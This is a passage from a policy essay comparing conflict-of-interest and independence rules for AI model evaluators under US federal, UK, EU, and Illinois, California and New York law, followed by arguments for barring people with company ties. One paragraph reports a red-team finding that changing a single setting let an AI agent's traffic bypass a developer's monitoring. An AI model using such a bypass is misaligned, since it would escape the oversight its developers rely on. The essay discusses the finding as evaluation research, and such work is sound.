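Dana left A three months before she joined CAISI, so this rule will apply to tests of A's models for her first nine months there. The regulation includes a similar example, in which an engineer resigns as vice president of an electronics company to join the Federal Aviation Administration and cuts every financial tie to the company. People would still be likely to question the engineer's impartiality on a contract in which the old company is a subcontractor. Dana was not a vice president, but she may have helped build the model she is now supposed to test.

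Dana may test B's model, because A is not a party to that test. The one-year rule does not address any wish she may have to see B fail. An employee who is worried about some other circumstance is supposed to raise it through the same process. In one example, a federal employee who has offered to buy a restaurant from a property developer should not judge the developer's bid for a government lease or a competitor's bid. Dana's case is different because those two companies want the same lease, whereas A and B could both pass their tests. Dana may also design the general method, since no specific company is a party to it.

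An official can still authorise Dana to test A's model if the government's interest in her doing the work outweighs the doubts people would have. Relevant factors include how much discretion the work involves, how sensitive it is, and how hard it would be to give it to someone else. CAISI is small, so the difficulty of finding a replacement will often favour authorisation, but testers' discretion over prompts, tools and scoring counts against it.

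The Office of Government Ethics gives examples of how this weighing might go. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, probably should not investigate insider trading at the brokerage he just left, but he might review one of its routine filings. Testing whether A's unreleased model can break into a power grid seems closer to the investigation than to the filing review. In another example, a tax auditor learns that her child has taken a job at the company she is auditing. She might be allowed to finish because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case as well, and others will review her work. CAISI could reason the same way about a tester whose husband joins A in the last week of a long evaluation.

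Once an official has authorised an employee to work on an evaluation, she cannot later step aside over the same circumstances. This stops her from dropping the work when it becomes uncomfortable, but it also means she should be sure before she asks for authorisation.

A year after leaving A, Dana can test its models without asking anyone. If her husband works there, the restriction lasts as long as he has that job, though what he does there may matter. In one example, a Defense Department employee tests aircraft electronics from a contractor whose human resources department has just hired the employee's adult child. The employee can reasonably continue, because the child's work has nothing to do with the electronics. The same reasoning might help Dana if her husband recruits staff for A, but not if he trained the model.

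The restrictions on Dana also depend on how he is paid. If he receives only a salary, section 208 bars her from work she knows will affect his job, salary or benefits. But AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, and his shares count as hers. If A is not publicly traded, she would have to stay out of any test that directly affects A, no matter how few shares he holds or how little his work has to do with the model.

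A note at the end of the regulation says that nothing in it should suggest employees must stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. An official therefore could not use the regulation to remove a tester from an evaluation for being an effective altruist. A tester who helped run an effective-altruist organisation would have a covered relationship with it, but a donation would not create one.

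### Payments on the way into government

Some companies may want to reward an employee for taking a government job. A separate rule can apply when a former employer pays someone more than $10,000, if it decided on the payment after learning about the government job and made it outside its established pay or benefits plan. Suppose A learns that Dana is going to CAISI and decides to let her keep $300,000 in shares that departing employees normally lose. Dana would then have to stay out of matters in which A is a party for two years after she received the shares. Selling them would remove her financial interest under section 208 but would not end the two-year bar.

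If A lets every departing engineer keep such shares under a written plan, the two-year rule does not apply. An older edition of the regulations, Office of Government Ethics (2022), gives the example of a company vice president nominated as an ambassador. His regular severance pay does not trigger the rule, but a special $50,000 payment from the board does. A company cannot always avoid the rule by writing a plan for people who enter government, since the Office of Government Ethics tells ethics officials to look closely at plans that benefit only those people. A separate criminal statute forbids outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary in return for government work.

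The two-year bar covers only matters with specific parties. In an example from Office of Government Ethics (2017), a former coal company employee who received a special payment may not help decide what the company must do to restore a mining site, but she may help draft a law on restoring all coal mines. Similarly, Dana could design the general test method as long as she no longer had a financial interest in A.

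Some presidents have set stricter limits for political appointees by requiring ethics pledges through executive orders. Clinton, Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all did so. Biden's pledge barred appointees for two years from working on particular matters involving a former employer or client. It also barred them from accepting "golden parachutes", payments that a company gives only to people who take government jobs.

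Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. The pledge never applied to ordinary career staff, so revoking it would not affect Dana. A politically appointed director from an AI company would now face the one-year rule on former employers instead of the pledge's two-year rule.

### Job offers and the next job

Suppose B offers Dana a job while she is testing its model. If she refuses at once, she can continue. If she replies that she would like to talk after the project ends, the regulations treat her as seeking employment, because postponing the conversation does not count as rejecting the offer. She must then stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect B, unless an official authorises her in writing to continue. This restriction covers the test of B's model and could cover a test of A's.

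Once Dana and B start negotiating, section 208 treats B's financial interests as Dana's, and she could continue only with a waiver. The exemption for small shareholdings does not cover her, because her interest comes from the prospective job.

Senior officials who file public financial reports must tell their ethics office within three working days of starting such negotiations. Dana files a confidential report, so this deadline does not apply to her. Her colleagues may have to rely on her to step aside when she should, and she may not want to tell them she is thinking of leaving.

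Federal law does not stop her from taking the job. Section 207, a criminal statute, mostly restricts former employees from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf. Dana could never represent B before a federal agency or court over an evaluation she had worked on, as long as the matter concerned the same parties. For two years after leaving CAISI, she also could not represent B over matters involving specific parties that were pending under her official responsibility in her last year there. Some senior officials may not lobby their old department about anything for at least a year.

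These rules let Dana start at B the day after she leaves CAISI and advise its engineers on how government testers work. If she has also tested A's later models, trade-secret law and any confidentiality agreement would forbid her from passing on A's secrets, but it would be hard to prove that she had used what she knew.

### Advisers, borrowed staff and contractors

The rules would be different if Dana joined CAISI as a special government employee, someone who may keep an outside job and whom the government expects to use for no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 expressly covers these employees. If Dana advised CAISI one day a week and worked at A the other four, she could not test A's model without a waiver, because A's interests would count as hers.

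The law is more lenient towards these part-time advisers in some ways. The ban on outside pay for government work does not cover them, so A could keep paying Dana's salary. If she sat on a federal advisory committee, the official could grant her a waiver if the need for her services outweighed the potential conflict. That standard is easier to meet than the usual one. But she could not get the certificate that lets regular employees put off tax on a sale.

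Universities, state governments and some nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Section 208 applies to people on these loans, and the lending institution counts as their employer. A professor on loan to CAISI therefore could not test a model that her university had built. If she is on leave from the university, an exemption in the Office of Government Ethics' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets her work on matters that affect the university only as one of many institutions. Companies cannot lend employees under this Act, so the government needs another legal route to borrow them.

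CAISI's guest researchers are harder to classify. A guest without a federal appointment is probably not an employee under section 208, so the limits on her work would come mainly from her agreement with NIST.

Contractors' staff are not federal employees, so neither section 208 nor the impartiality regulation applies to them. Federal purchasing rules deal mainly with conflicts of the contractor as a whole. Their provisions on personal conflicts cover contractor staff who help the government buy things, which leaves out most people who run tests. An agency can write stricter terms into a contract. If it does not, Dana could keep her $2 million in shares, take a job with a testing contractor, and evaluate A's model for CAISI without breaking section 208. Doing that work as a CAISI employee while holding the shares could be a crime.

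### Who decides and what the public can see

For a regular employee such as Dana, the main decisions fall to different people:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to step aside | The employee first; an ethics official or other authorised official can overrule her | Usually nothing, because most employees need not put a recusal in writing |
| Whether to waive section 208 | The official who appointed her | A copy on request, possibly with some details removed |
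| Whether to authorise work involving a former employer or a spouse's employer | An official whom the agency has authorised to decide | Usually nothing |
| Whether to waive the two-year bar after a large payment | The head of the agency or a delegate | Usually nothing |
| Whether her financial disclosure reveals a conflict | An ethics official | Nothing for most staff; senior officials' reports are public |

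The Office of Government Ethics notes that even if none of these rules bars Dana from a task, her supervisor may give it to someone else because of how her involvement would look. Without any new law, CAISI could therefore bar staff who used to work at AI companies, for three years, from evaluating those companies' models. It could also use this power to take someone off a task for bad reasons, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

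The public can learn most about waivers of section 208, although the Office of Government Ethics' *Public availability of agency waivers* lets an agency withhold information that freedom-of-information law exempts from release. An authorisation to work on a former employer's model may leave no written record, because the official need not write it down unless the employee asks, though a careful official probably would.

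Suppose CAISI authorises Dana to test A's model six months after she left A, and she finds nothing dangerous. B has no reliable way to learn that a recent A employee ran the test. If she instead tests B's model and reports a danger, B may not know that she worked for A. Authorising her may have been sensible in both cases, but neither company can judge that without knowing about the authorisation.

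### What the rules miss

Under the one-year limit on former employers, someone who spent ten years at A can test its models a year after leaving, just like someone who spent ten months there. Loyalty and resentment do not reliably fade in a year. Some limit is necessary, because a permanent bar would keep an engineer who had worked at three developers off much of the centre's work for the rest of her career. But the ethics office could have tied the period to how long she worked at each developer or whether she helped to build the model.

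Friendships do not create covered relationships, though the regulation gives the example of a Defense Department employee who leads the testing of a jet engine and whose lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee could reasonably conclude that people would doubt the results. But the employee normally has to raise the concern, and the judgment is much harder for a tester with fifteen former colleagues at A, four of whom come to her birthday party. CAISI would have very few experienced testers left if every such friendship disqualified people, but most social ties in the field would fall outside the rules if only a lifelong best friend did.

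The largest gap in the rules may be an employee's hopes of a future job. The rules on job-seeking apply only once she contacts a company about work or fails to reject its approach. Before that, she can plan to join B in two years and tell nobody. The job might be worth far more to her than the $15,000 in shares that the exemption allows, and she might think that every favourable report on B's models improves her chances. Even if she disclosed her hopes, recusal would not work well, because she might be glad to work for any of the companies whose models she tests.

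Ben, the tester who hoped to return to his old developer, could therefore spend three years at CAISI testing models from that developer's competitors. He would never have to step aside if he owned no shares and didn't call the company until after his last day.

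## Independence rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and US states

British rules are stricter than American ones about the jobs officials take after leaving government, but looser about conflicts from the jobs they held before joining. If Ben had tested models for UK AISI instead of CAISI, he would probably have needed permission to return to his old developer. The European Union requires the outside experts who test models for it to be independent of all AI companies, including competitors of the model's developer. In the United States, Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 on the private organisations that audit developers.

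### British civil servants

UK AISI's staff are civil servants, so they follow the same rules as officials who work on telecoms or space policy. Under the Civil Service Management Code, they must declare any business interests and shares that they could benefit through their official position, including any that they know their spouse, partner or child holds. The department can then tell staff to keep, sell or otherwise manage the shares.

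Unlike the American rules, the code sets no amount below which shares are exempt, so a manager could object to a £500 holding or accept one worth £50,000. If Anna worked in London and declared her shares, her managers could make her sell them, assign her to evaluate another company's model or let her continue. If she hid them, she would normally face disciplinary action rather than prosecution.

The code also has no equivalent of the American one-year rule on former employers. A tester who left OpenAI last month has to follow the Civil Service Code, which requires objectivity and impartiality, but managers largely decide whether she may test OpenAI's models. This discretion would be harder to defend at UK AISI than at CAISI, because UK AISI is much larger and could usually find someone to replace her for a few months.

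Security vetting is separate from conflict-of-interest screening. UK AISI's job adverts have typically required the government's baseline check and preferred people who can get counter-terrorism clearance, with higher levels for some posts. The more thorough checks cover a person's finances, but mainly to find debts or other problems that might expose them to pressure.

The Business Appointment Rules can apply for up to two years after someone leaves the civil service. An official may have to apply for permission to take a job if, for example, she has seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. Many testers who move to a developer will have seen such information, since they work on unreleased models from several companies. The department can approve the job, attach conditions or impose a waiting period. It decides most cases, while the Civil Service Commission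 handles those of the most senior officials.

A waiting period suits the problem Clara posed, because details of an unreleased model lose much of their value within months. It also means the government does not have to prove that she passed on a secret. But the rules are not statutory, and a former official who ignores them risks little more than bad publicity. Like the American rules, they do not address a tester's hopes of a job years later.

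### Ian Hogarth's investments

The best-known British conflict of interest concerned Ian Hogarth, the institute's first chair. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and had co-founded the venture capital firm Plural. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed him to lead the taskforce that became the institute, where he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

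The government treated the investments as a conflict it could manage. Hogarth reportedly agreed to measures that included selling relevant holdings, and he took the job. Burns had also reportedly given up valuable Anthropic stock, but the White House removed him within days. The cases are not perfectly comparable, because Sunak's government had no feud with Anthropic and had chosen Hogarth itself, but they show that a government can appoint someone with a financial history at a developer if it wants to.

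Divestment is harder for a venture investor than for an engineer like Dana, who can sell her shares in A. A partner in a venture fund may be entitled to part of its future profits, which depend on dozens of companies, and usually can't sell that right at short notice. Some of those companies may build their products on a model that the institute tests.

This was less of a problem for Hogarth, as chair, than it would have been for a tester. A chair can recruit researchers and set priorities without scoring a model's answers, so staff could keep him away from individual results. He could still influence which companies they tested and how hard they pushed for access.

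### The EU's outside experts

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a scientific panel to advise the EU AI Office. Panel members help develop tests and can alert the office to a model that may pose serious risks across the Union. Article 68 requires members to have expertise in AI, to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". A provider is roughly a company that develops an AI product and puts it on the market. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

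The test covers ties to any provider, so a tie to a rival matters as much as a tie to the developer being evaluated. Clara could not plausibly meet it while on loan from an AI company, whichever company's model she was testing. US federal rules address ties to rivals mainly when the tester has a financial interest in the rival.

A strict reading of the test would also exclude people with harmless ties. Thousands of businesses, including makers of hospital software, provide AI systems. A professor who earns €2,000 a year advising one of these makers has a tie to a provider, but the company gains nothing if she misjudges whether a chatbot can help hackers. Article 68 does not define how strong a tie must be to destroy independence or how long a tie lasts, so Dana might or might not qualify three months after leaving A and selling her shares.

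The Commission set out some of the details in Implementing Regulation 2025/454, adopted in March 2025. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members must declare their interests, keep the declarations up to date, and stay out of any work where they have a conflict. The AI Act itself requires the declarations to be public. A developer that doubts an expert's fairness can therefore look up that expert's interests, which it could not do for most CAISI testers.

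Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents a company has supplied do not show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate serious risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts as evaluators, from the panel or elsewhere, and they must meet the same conditions as panel members. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. It is to set the procedure for choosing these experts in further rules.

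The AI Office's own employees are covered by different rules, the EU's Staff Regulations. Before hiring someone, the Commission must check whether she has a personal interest that could impair her independence. Once hired, she must report any such interest in a matter she handles and normally stay out of that matter. For two years after leaving, she must tell the Commission before taking another job. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if the job relates to her last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests.

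An engineer who has just left A might therefore find it easier to join the AI Office than to qualify as one of its outside experts. The difference is partly justified, because an employee gives up her other jobs and works under a manager who can move her to another model, while an outside expert usually keeps a separate career. But if both would run the same hacking test on the same model, it is hard to see why a job at A six months ago should count against only one of them.

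### External evaluators under the EU code of practice

Developers can also bring in evaluators themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests.

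Under the code, an independent evaluator does not depend on the developer financially or for its operations or management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. The evaluator must also know the relevant risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect confidential material. These conditions apply to the evaluator as an organisation, and the code sets no waiting period for staff who used to work at the developer. Whether a fee creates financial dependence presumably depends on how much of the evaluator's income comes from that developer.

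A developer does not need an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when it can show that its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early for an evaluator and found nobody suitable. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

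The second exception is a reasonable response to a shortage of evaluators, but the developer runs the search. Suppose it offers ten days with the model and a small fee, and the only three qualified organisations decline. It could truthfully report that it found nobody, even if better terms would have attracted all three. The exception would be harder to abuse if developers had to publish the terms they offered.

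### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

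The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that it has done so. A company that first meets these criteria after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

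This audit differs from a model evaluation because the auditor checks the company's testing and does not have to repeat it. If a company commits in its framework to a week of hacking tests before releasing each model, the auditor checks whether the company ran them and what it did with the results. The auditor must still have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of such models.

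The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It contains no exemption for small holdings, so owning a single share in a developer would apparently disqualify an auditing firm. But the Act does not define "financial interest". A consulting firm that owned no shares in a developer but earned $200 million a year helping clients install the developer's models would lose a great deal if the developer ran into trouble. A court would have to decide whether that income counts as a financial interest.

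The ban covers the auditing firm but does not clearly extend to its staff. Dana could leave A, keep her $2 million in shares, join the firm and help audit A a month later. The Act has no look-back period during which a past job at the developer disqualifies someone. The audit report must instead list everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The developer has to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. None of these grounds obviously covers Dana's shareholding, although the developer might argue that a privacy law protects it. If the developer did not redact the shareholding, the public would learn more about her than about a CAISI tester whom an official had authorised to work on a former employer's model.

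The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but is not allowed to make the payment or its size depend on the result. The Act does not stop the developer from replacing an auditor whose last report it disliked, and no state official has to approve the choice beforehand. Developers may also require auditors to read documents on the company's premises and limit the notes they take. These limits protect secrets from someone like Clara, but could make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding.

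Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules. A developer that fails to get the required independent audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in far more. The Act penalizes the developer, so an auditor who conceals a conflict faces no penalty under it, though other laws might apply.

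Unlike the EU code, the Act has no exception for a developer that cannot find a suitable auditor. This gives developers a reason to help new auditing firms get started, provided they don't buy shares in them. A developer could also comply through a federal law that Illinois has recognised as equivalent, but only if that law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

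### California

California has written more detailed rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills together in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells certain AI audits, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as specially qualified.

Under AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), an auditor must be on a state register from 1 January 2029 to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how well a model hacks would probably fall outside this definition unless it formed part of such an audit.

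A registered auditor must turn down work if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. The consulting firm with $200 million in income from A's models would struggle to pass this test. The wording could also cover an auditor with a large stake in one of A's rivals, because the stake might well affect its objectivity.

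The register's rules also bar an auditor from reviewing its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if the company being audited employed her in the previous 12 months and she had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. If Dana helped run A's safety tests, she would have to wait a year after leaving A before auditing them. A former recruiter at A could start at once unless some other tie made her unsuitable.

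California's 12-month rule is narrower than the US federal rule, which covers any former employer, but it is stricter in that AB 1405 has no procedure for authorising exceptions.

People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterward, but legislators dropped that ban. Dana could therefore sign the audit report on Friday and apply to A the next day, so the remaining rule does little to stop her from hoping for a job there while she works on the audit. The 12-month ban would have weakened that incentive, but it would also have made auditing less attractive to engineers who expect to return to industry.

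Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from these independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. A large accounting firm could therefore audit a developer without being directly subject to California's 12-month rule, while a small technical auditor would have to follow it. The accounting standards also cover independence and competence, and accountants have much more experience applying them than AI specialists do, but they were written largely for company accounts.

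The state's Government Operations Agency runs the register, and the auditors fund it through annual fees. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, refer the case to the attorney general, and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. Complaints about accountants go to the state accountancy board. The bill sets no fines, but removal would be a serious punishment for a firm that gets most of its income from these audits. The agency can also adopt stricter standards, so it might be able to restore the waiting period that legislators took out.

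SB 813 creates a separate status, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who have shown they can assess AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must decide by 1 January 2028 who qualifies and how to suspend or remove those who fall short. It must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The organisation may charge that company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The bill sets no look-back period.

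Developers do not have to use these organisations. An early version of SB 813 would have given them a strong reason to, by making certification a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could rebut. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but not conclusive. Developers therefore have less to gain from finding a lenient auditor and less reason to hire any auditor.

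The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the technology and work for companies that the rules will affect, but they also have an interest in who inspects those companies. Including competitors may help, since companies would probably object to a rule that favoured a rival, but they could easily agree on a rule that was too lenient on all of them.

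### New York

New York's RAISE Act has no independence test for outside evaluators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendment that finalized it in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. Unlike Illinois, New York does not require an annual independent audit. If a developer hired a firm in which it owned half the shares, describing that arrangement would still count as describing its use of a third party.

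A might be penalized if it called that firm independent. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same maximums as in Illinois. These penalties give developers a reason to be careful about what they claim, but developers can also avoid them by saying less.

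A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will cover its costs. The office can also issue rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Those rules might ask developers for more detail about their evaluators' ties, which would be a modest addition to what developers already have to report.

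### The regimes compared

The table below sets these rules beside the American federal ones.

| Regime | Ties covered | Look-back | Main remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees | Financial interests, including some in rivals; recent employers; close family | One year for a former employer, or two after some large payments | Recusal, sale of shares or a waiver | Ethics officials and the employee's agency |
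| UK AISI staff | Shares and business interests, including those of close family; some later jobs | No fixed period; the rules on later jobs last up to two years | Sale of shares, a change of duties or a waiting period | Mostly the department |
| EU scientific panel and appointed experts | Ties to any AI provider, including rivals | No period stated in the AI Act | Exclusion; public declaration and recusal for panel members | The Commission and its AI Office |
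| EU AI Office staff | Personal interests, including family and financial ones; some later jobs | No fixed period; the rules on later jobs last two years | Recusal, or a ban or conditions on a later job | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | None | Choice of another evaluator, or none if the search fails | The developer, subject to checks by the AI Office |
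| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Financial interests between developer and auditor; staff conflicts | None | Exclusion of the firm; disclosure for its staff | The developer; the attorney general can sue |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Any relationship likely to impair independence; own work; job talks during the audit | 12 months for staff who worked on the subject of the audit | Exclusion from the audit; removal from the register | The auditor, then the state agency; the accountancy board for accountants |
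| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | Conflicts of interest; control by the assessed company | None in the statute | Refusal, suspension or loss of designation | The state agency |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None specified | None | Disclosure of how far third parties were involved | The developer; the attorney general can sue over false statements |

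## The case for barring people with company ties

Most current rules manage people's ties to developers and exclude those people only from particular work. An exclusionist would go further and bar anyone with such ties from evaluating models. That would be the simplest way to deal with conflicts of interest, because people with ties would have no opportunity to misjudge a model.

### Three bars of different reach

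Such a rule could take three forms:

- A current-ties bar excludes anyone who works for a developer or owns its shares.
- A time-limited bar also excludes anyone who left a developer within a set period, such as three years.
- A lifetime bar excludes anyone who has ever worked for a developer.

Dana left developer A three months ago with $2 million in shares. A bar on current ties would no longer apply to her once she sold them. A three-year bar would exclude her for another two years and nine months, and a lifetime bar would prevent her from ever testing models. Each bar could apply to all evaluation work, or only to tests of the developer that employed the person or whose shares she owns.

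Barring people with current ties has the most support, though usually in its narrower version. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, reports in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of that company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) endorse a similar rule in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. That rule, from Stosz and colleagues (2025), also covers shares owned by immediate family. The EU goes further by requiring its outside experts to be independent of every AI provider.

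*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closest to the time-limited bar. It calls for cooling-off periods and for lead auditors with no direct financial stake. If a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, recent company staff could still do narrow tasks as subcontractors.

Nobody appears to have argued publicly for a lifetime bar. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes an argument that could partly support one, though he does not propose barring anyone. He objects that staff move freely between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and thinks this remains a problem even if former employees have sold their shares or changed their views. At CAISI, a lifetime bar would remove Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom Transformer names as an example of the centre's technical talent.

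### The argument and its first premise

An exclusionist can argue as follows:

1. Evaluation depends on judgements that outsiders cannot check.
2. Ties sway those judgements without the tester noticing.
3. Developers have so much at stake that even a small sway matters.
4. Disclosure and recusal do not remove the sway.
5. The public has to trust the result, and ties damage that trust even when the tester is fair.
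6. Therefore, people with ties to developers should not test models.

How far the conclusion reaches depends on how well each premise holds up.

A METR project at Anthropic supports the claim that outsiders cannot check a tester's judgement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic bypass the monitoring entirely. METR said that some flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. If the tester had missed this flaw or thought it too minor to report, readers would have had no way of knowing.

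Supporters of a bar can argue that evaluators still use judgement when software runs the tests, because people set up those tests and interpret the results. This is a reply to the objection that automation, now used for many tests, leaves less room for judgement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of good practices for automated evaluations that a network of government bodies had agreed on. AISI describes these practices as having evaluators decide whether to look for a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.

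The reply is right about the choices, but under the same practices, evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results. An outsider who can rerun a test doesn't have to trust the person who ran it first, so the premise is much stronger for secret or exploratory work than for a published automated test. As Transformer reported, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. The case for barring people with company ties from testing at the centre is therefore stronger than it would be if the assessments were published.

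### Bias that the tester does not notice

Kalkar and colleagues argue that biases can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present results, even without conscious intent. They point to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because experts with good intentions can still be biased. Ben, who counted three ambiguous results against a competitor of his old employer, may therefore have believed each judgement was correct.

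A tester's honesty is a poor defence against biases she is unaware of, but this problem applies to everyone. A professor who has never worked for a developer may be just as unaware of her own. To justify barring former staff, supporters of a bar have to show that an old job sways people more than whatever influences their replacements. The best evidence comes from studies of inspectors and auditors in other fields. Kalkar and colleagues want institutions to manage bias as a foreseeable condition, and they doubt that organisational separation is enough protection.

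Another objection is that former employees, such as Beth Barnes of METR, may be harsher on their old company than an outsider would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, seems unlikely to favour OpenAI. He complained to NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

Supporters of a bar can reply that harshness is also a bias, and that a former employer is as entitled to a fair test as the public is. Whether a former employee is harsh or lenient may depend on why she left and whom she still talks to, and readers of her report will rarely know either. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Many people want a bar because they fear that former staff will let dangerous models through, and if some former staff are harsh, that is less likely on average.

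*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) proposes a different remedy, which is to give early access to a group of outside auditors who have diverse interests and whom the developer does not select. If an admirer and a critic of company A test its model separately and both find that it solves six of the twenty hacking tasks, their agreement is arguably better evidence than a single result from someone with no ties.

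### How much developers have at stake

Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. If a bad evaluation lowered its value by 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion, which is 2,000 times CAISI's annual budget. Competition adds to the pressure. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lack "huge moats" and are "definitely vulnerable". The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight competitors, which anyone can download and run. A one-month delay would use up almost a quarter of that lead.

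However, these are stakes for the company and its shareholders. While Dana owns $2 million in A's shares, a 1% fall costs her $20,000, but it costs her nothing once she has sold them. The size of the stakes is therefore a strong reason for the bar on current ties, and a much weaker one for barring people who left years ago and own no shares.

Supporters of exclusion might point out that a company with billions at risk will use any influence it can find, and that former colleagues are easy to approach. But the company could also hint at a well-paid job to a tester who has spent her whole career at a university. None of the three bars would prevent this, because they cover only past and present ties.

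### What disclosure and recusal leave in place

METR mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Supporters of barring people with company ties would say that disclosure warns readers about a problem without fixing it. Suppose a tester who used to work at an AI company reports that its model solved six of twenty tasks. Readers who know about her old job still can't tell whether a neutral tester would have reported six, eight or fourteen.

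Recusal does more, because it takes her off the test. But she may still influence the result if she designs the methods her colleagues use, or if they like her and hesitate to call her old company's model dangerous. These effects could well matter in a small centre.

But a bar that covers only A's models amounts to compulsory recusal from testing them. It would leave the same indirect influence in place, because she would still work in the office and test other companies' models. Exclusionists who think recusal is inadequate therefore have to argue for the broader bar, which keeps her out of all evaluation work. That bar has the least public support and would exclude the most people from a field that is already short of staff.

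### Friendships and shared beliefs

Even the broad version covers only jobs and shares. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. It also disclosed that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen and colleagues (2026) that evaluators and company employees often have similar ideas about AI risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture".

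People can have these ties without having worked for a developer. The Biden-era officials in the Washington Examiner story had ties to a nonprofit funded by an Anthropic investor, and none of the three bars would cover ties of that kind.

An exclusionist can reply that a partial remedy is better than none. Someone who spent ten years at A probably has more friends there than someone who spent those years at a university, and an ethics official can verify a job much more easily than a friendship. A bar on former staff would exclude many people with close friends at A without anyone having to ask about their friendships. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators can hold views and still be neutral, as long as those views don't decide the findings in advance. An exclusionist can accept this and say that the bar was never meant to deal with beliefs.

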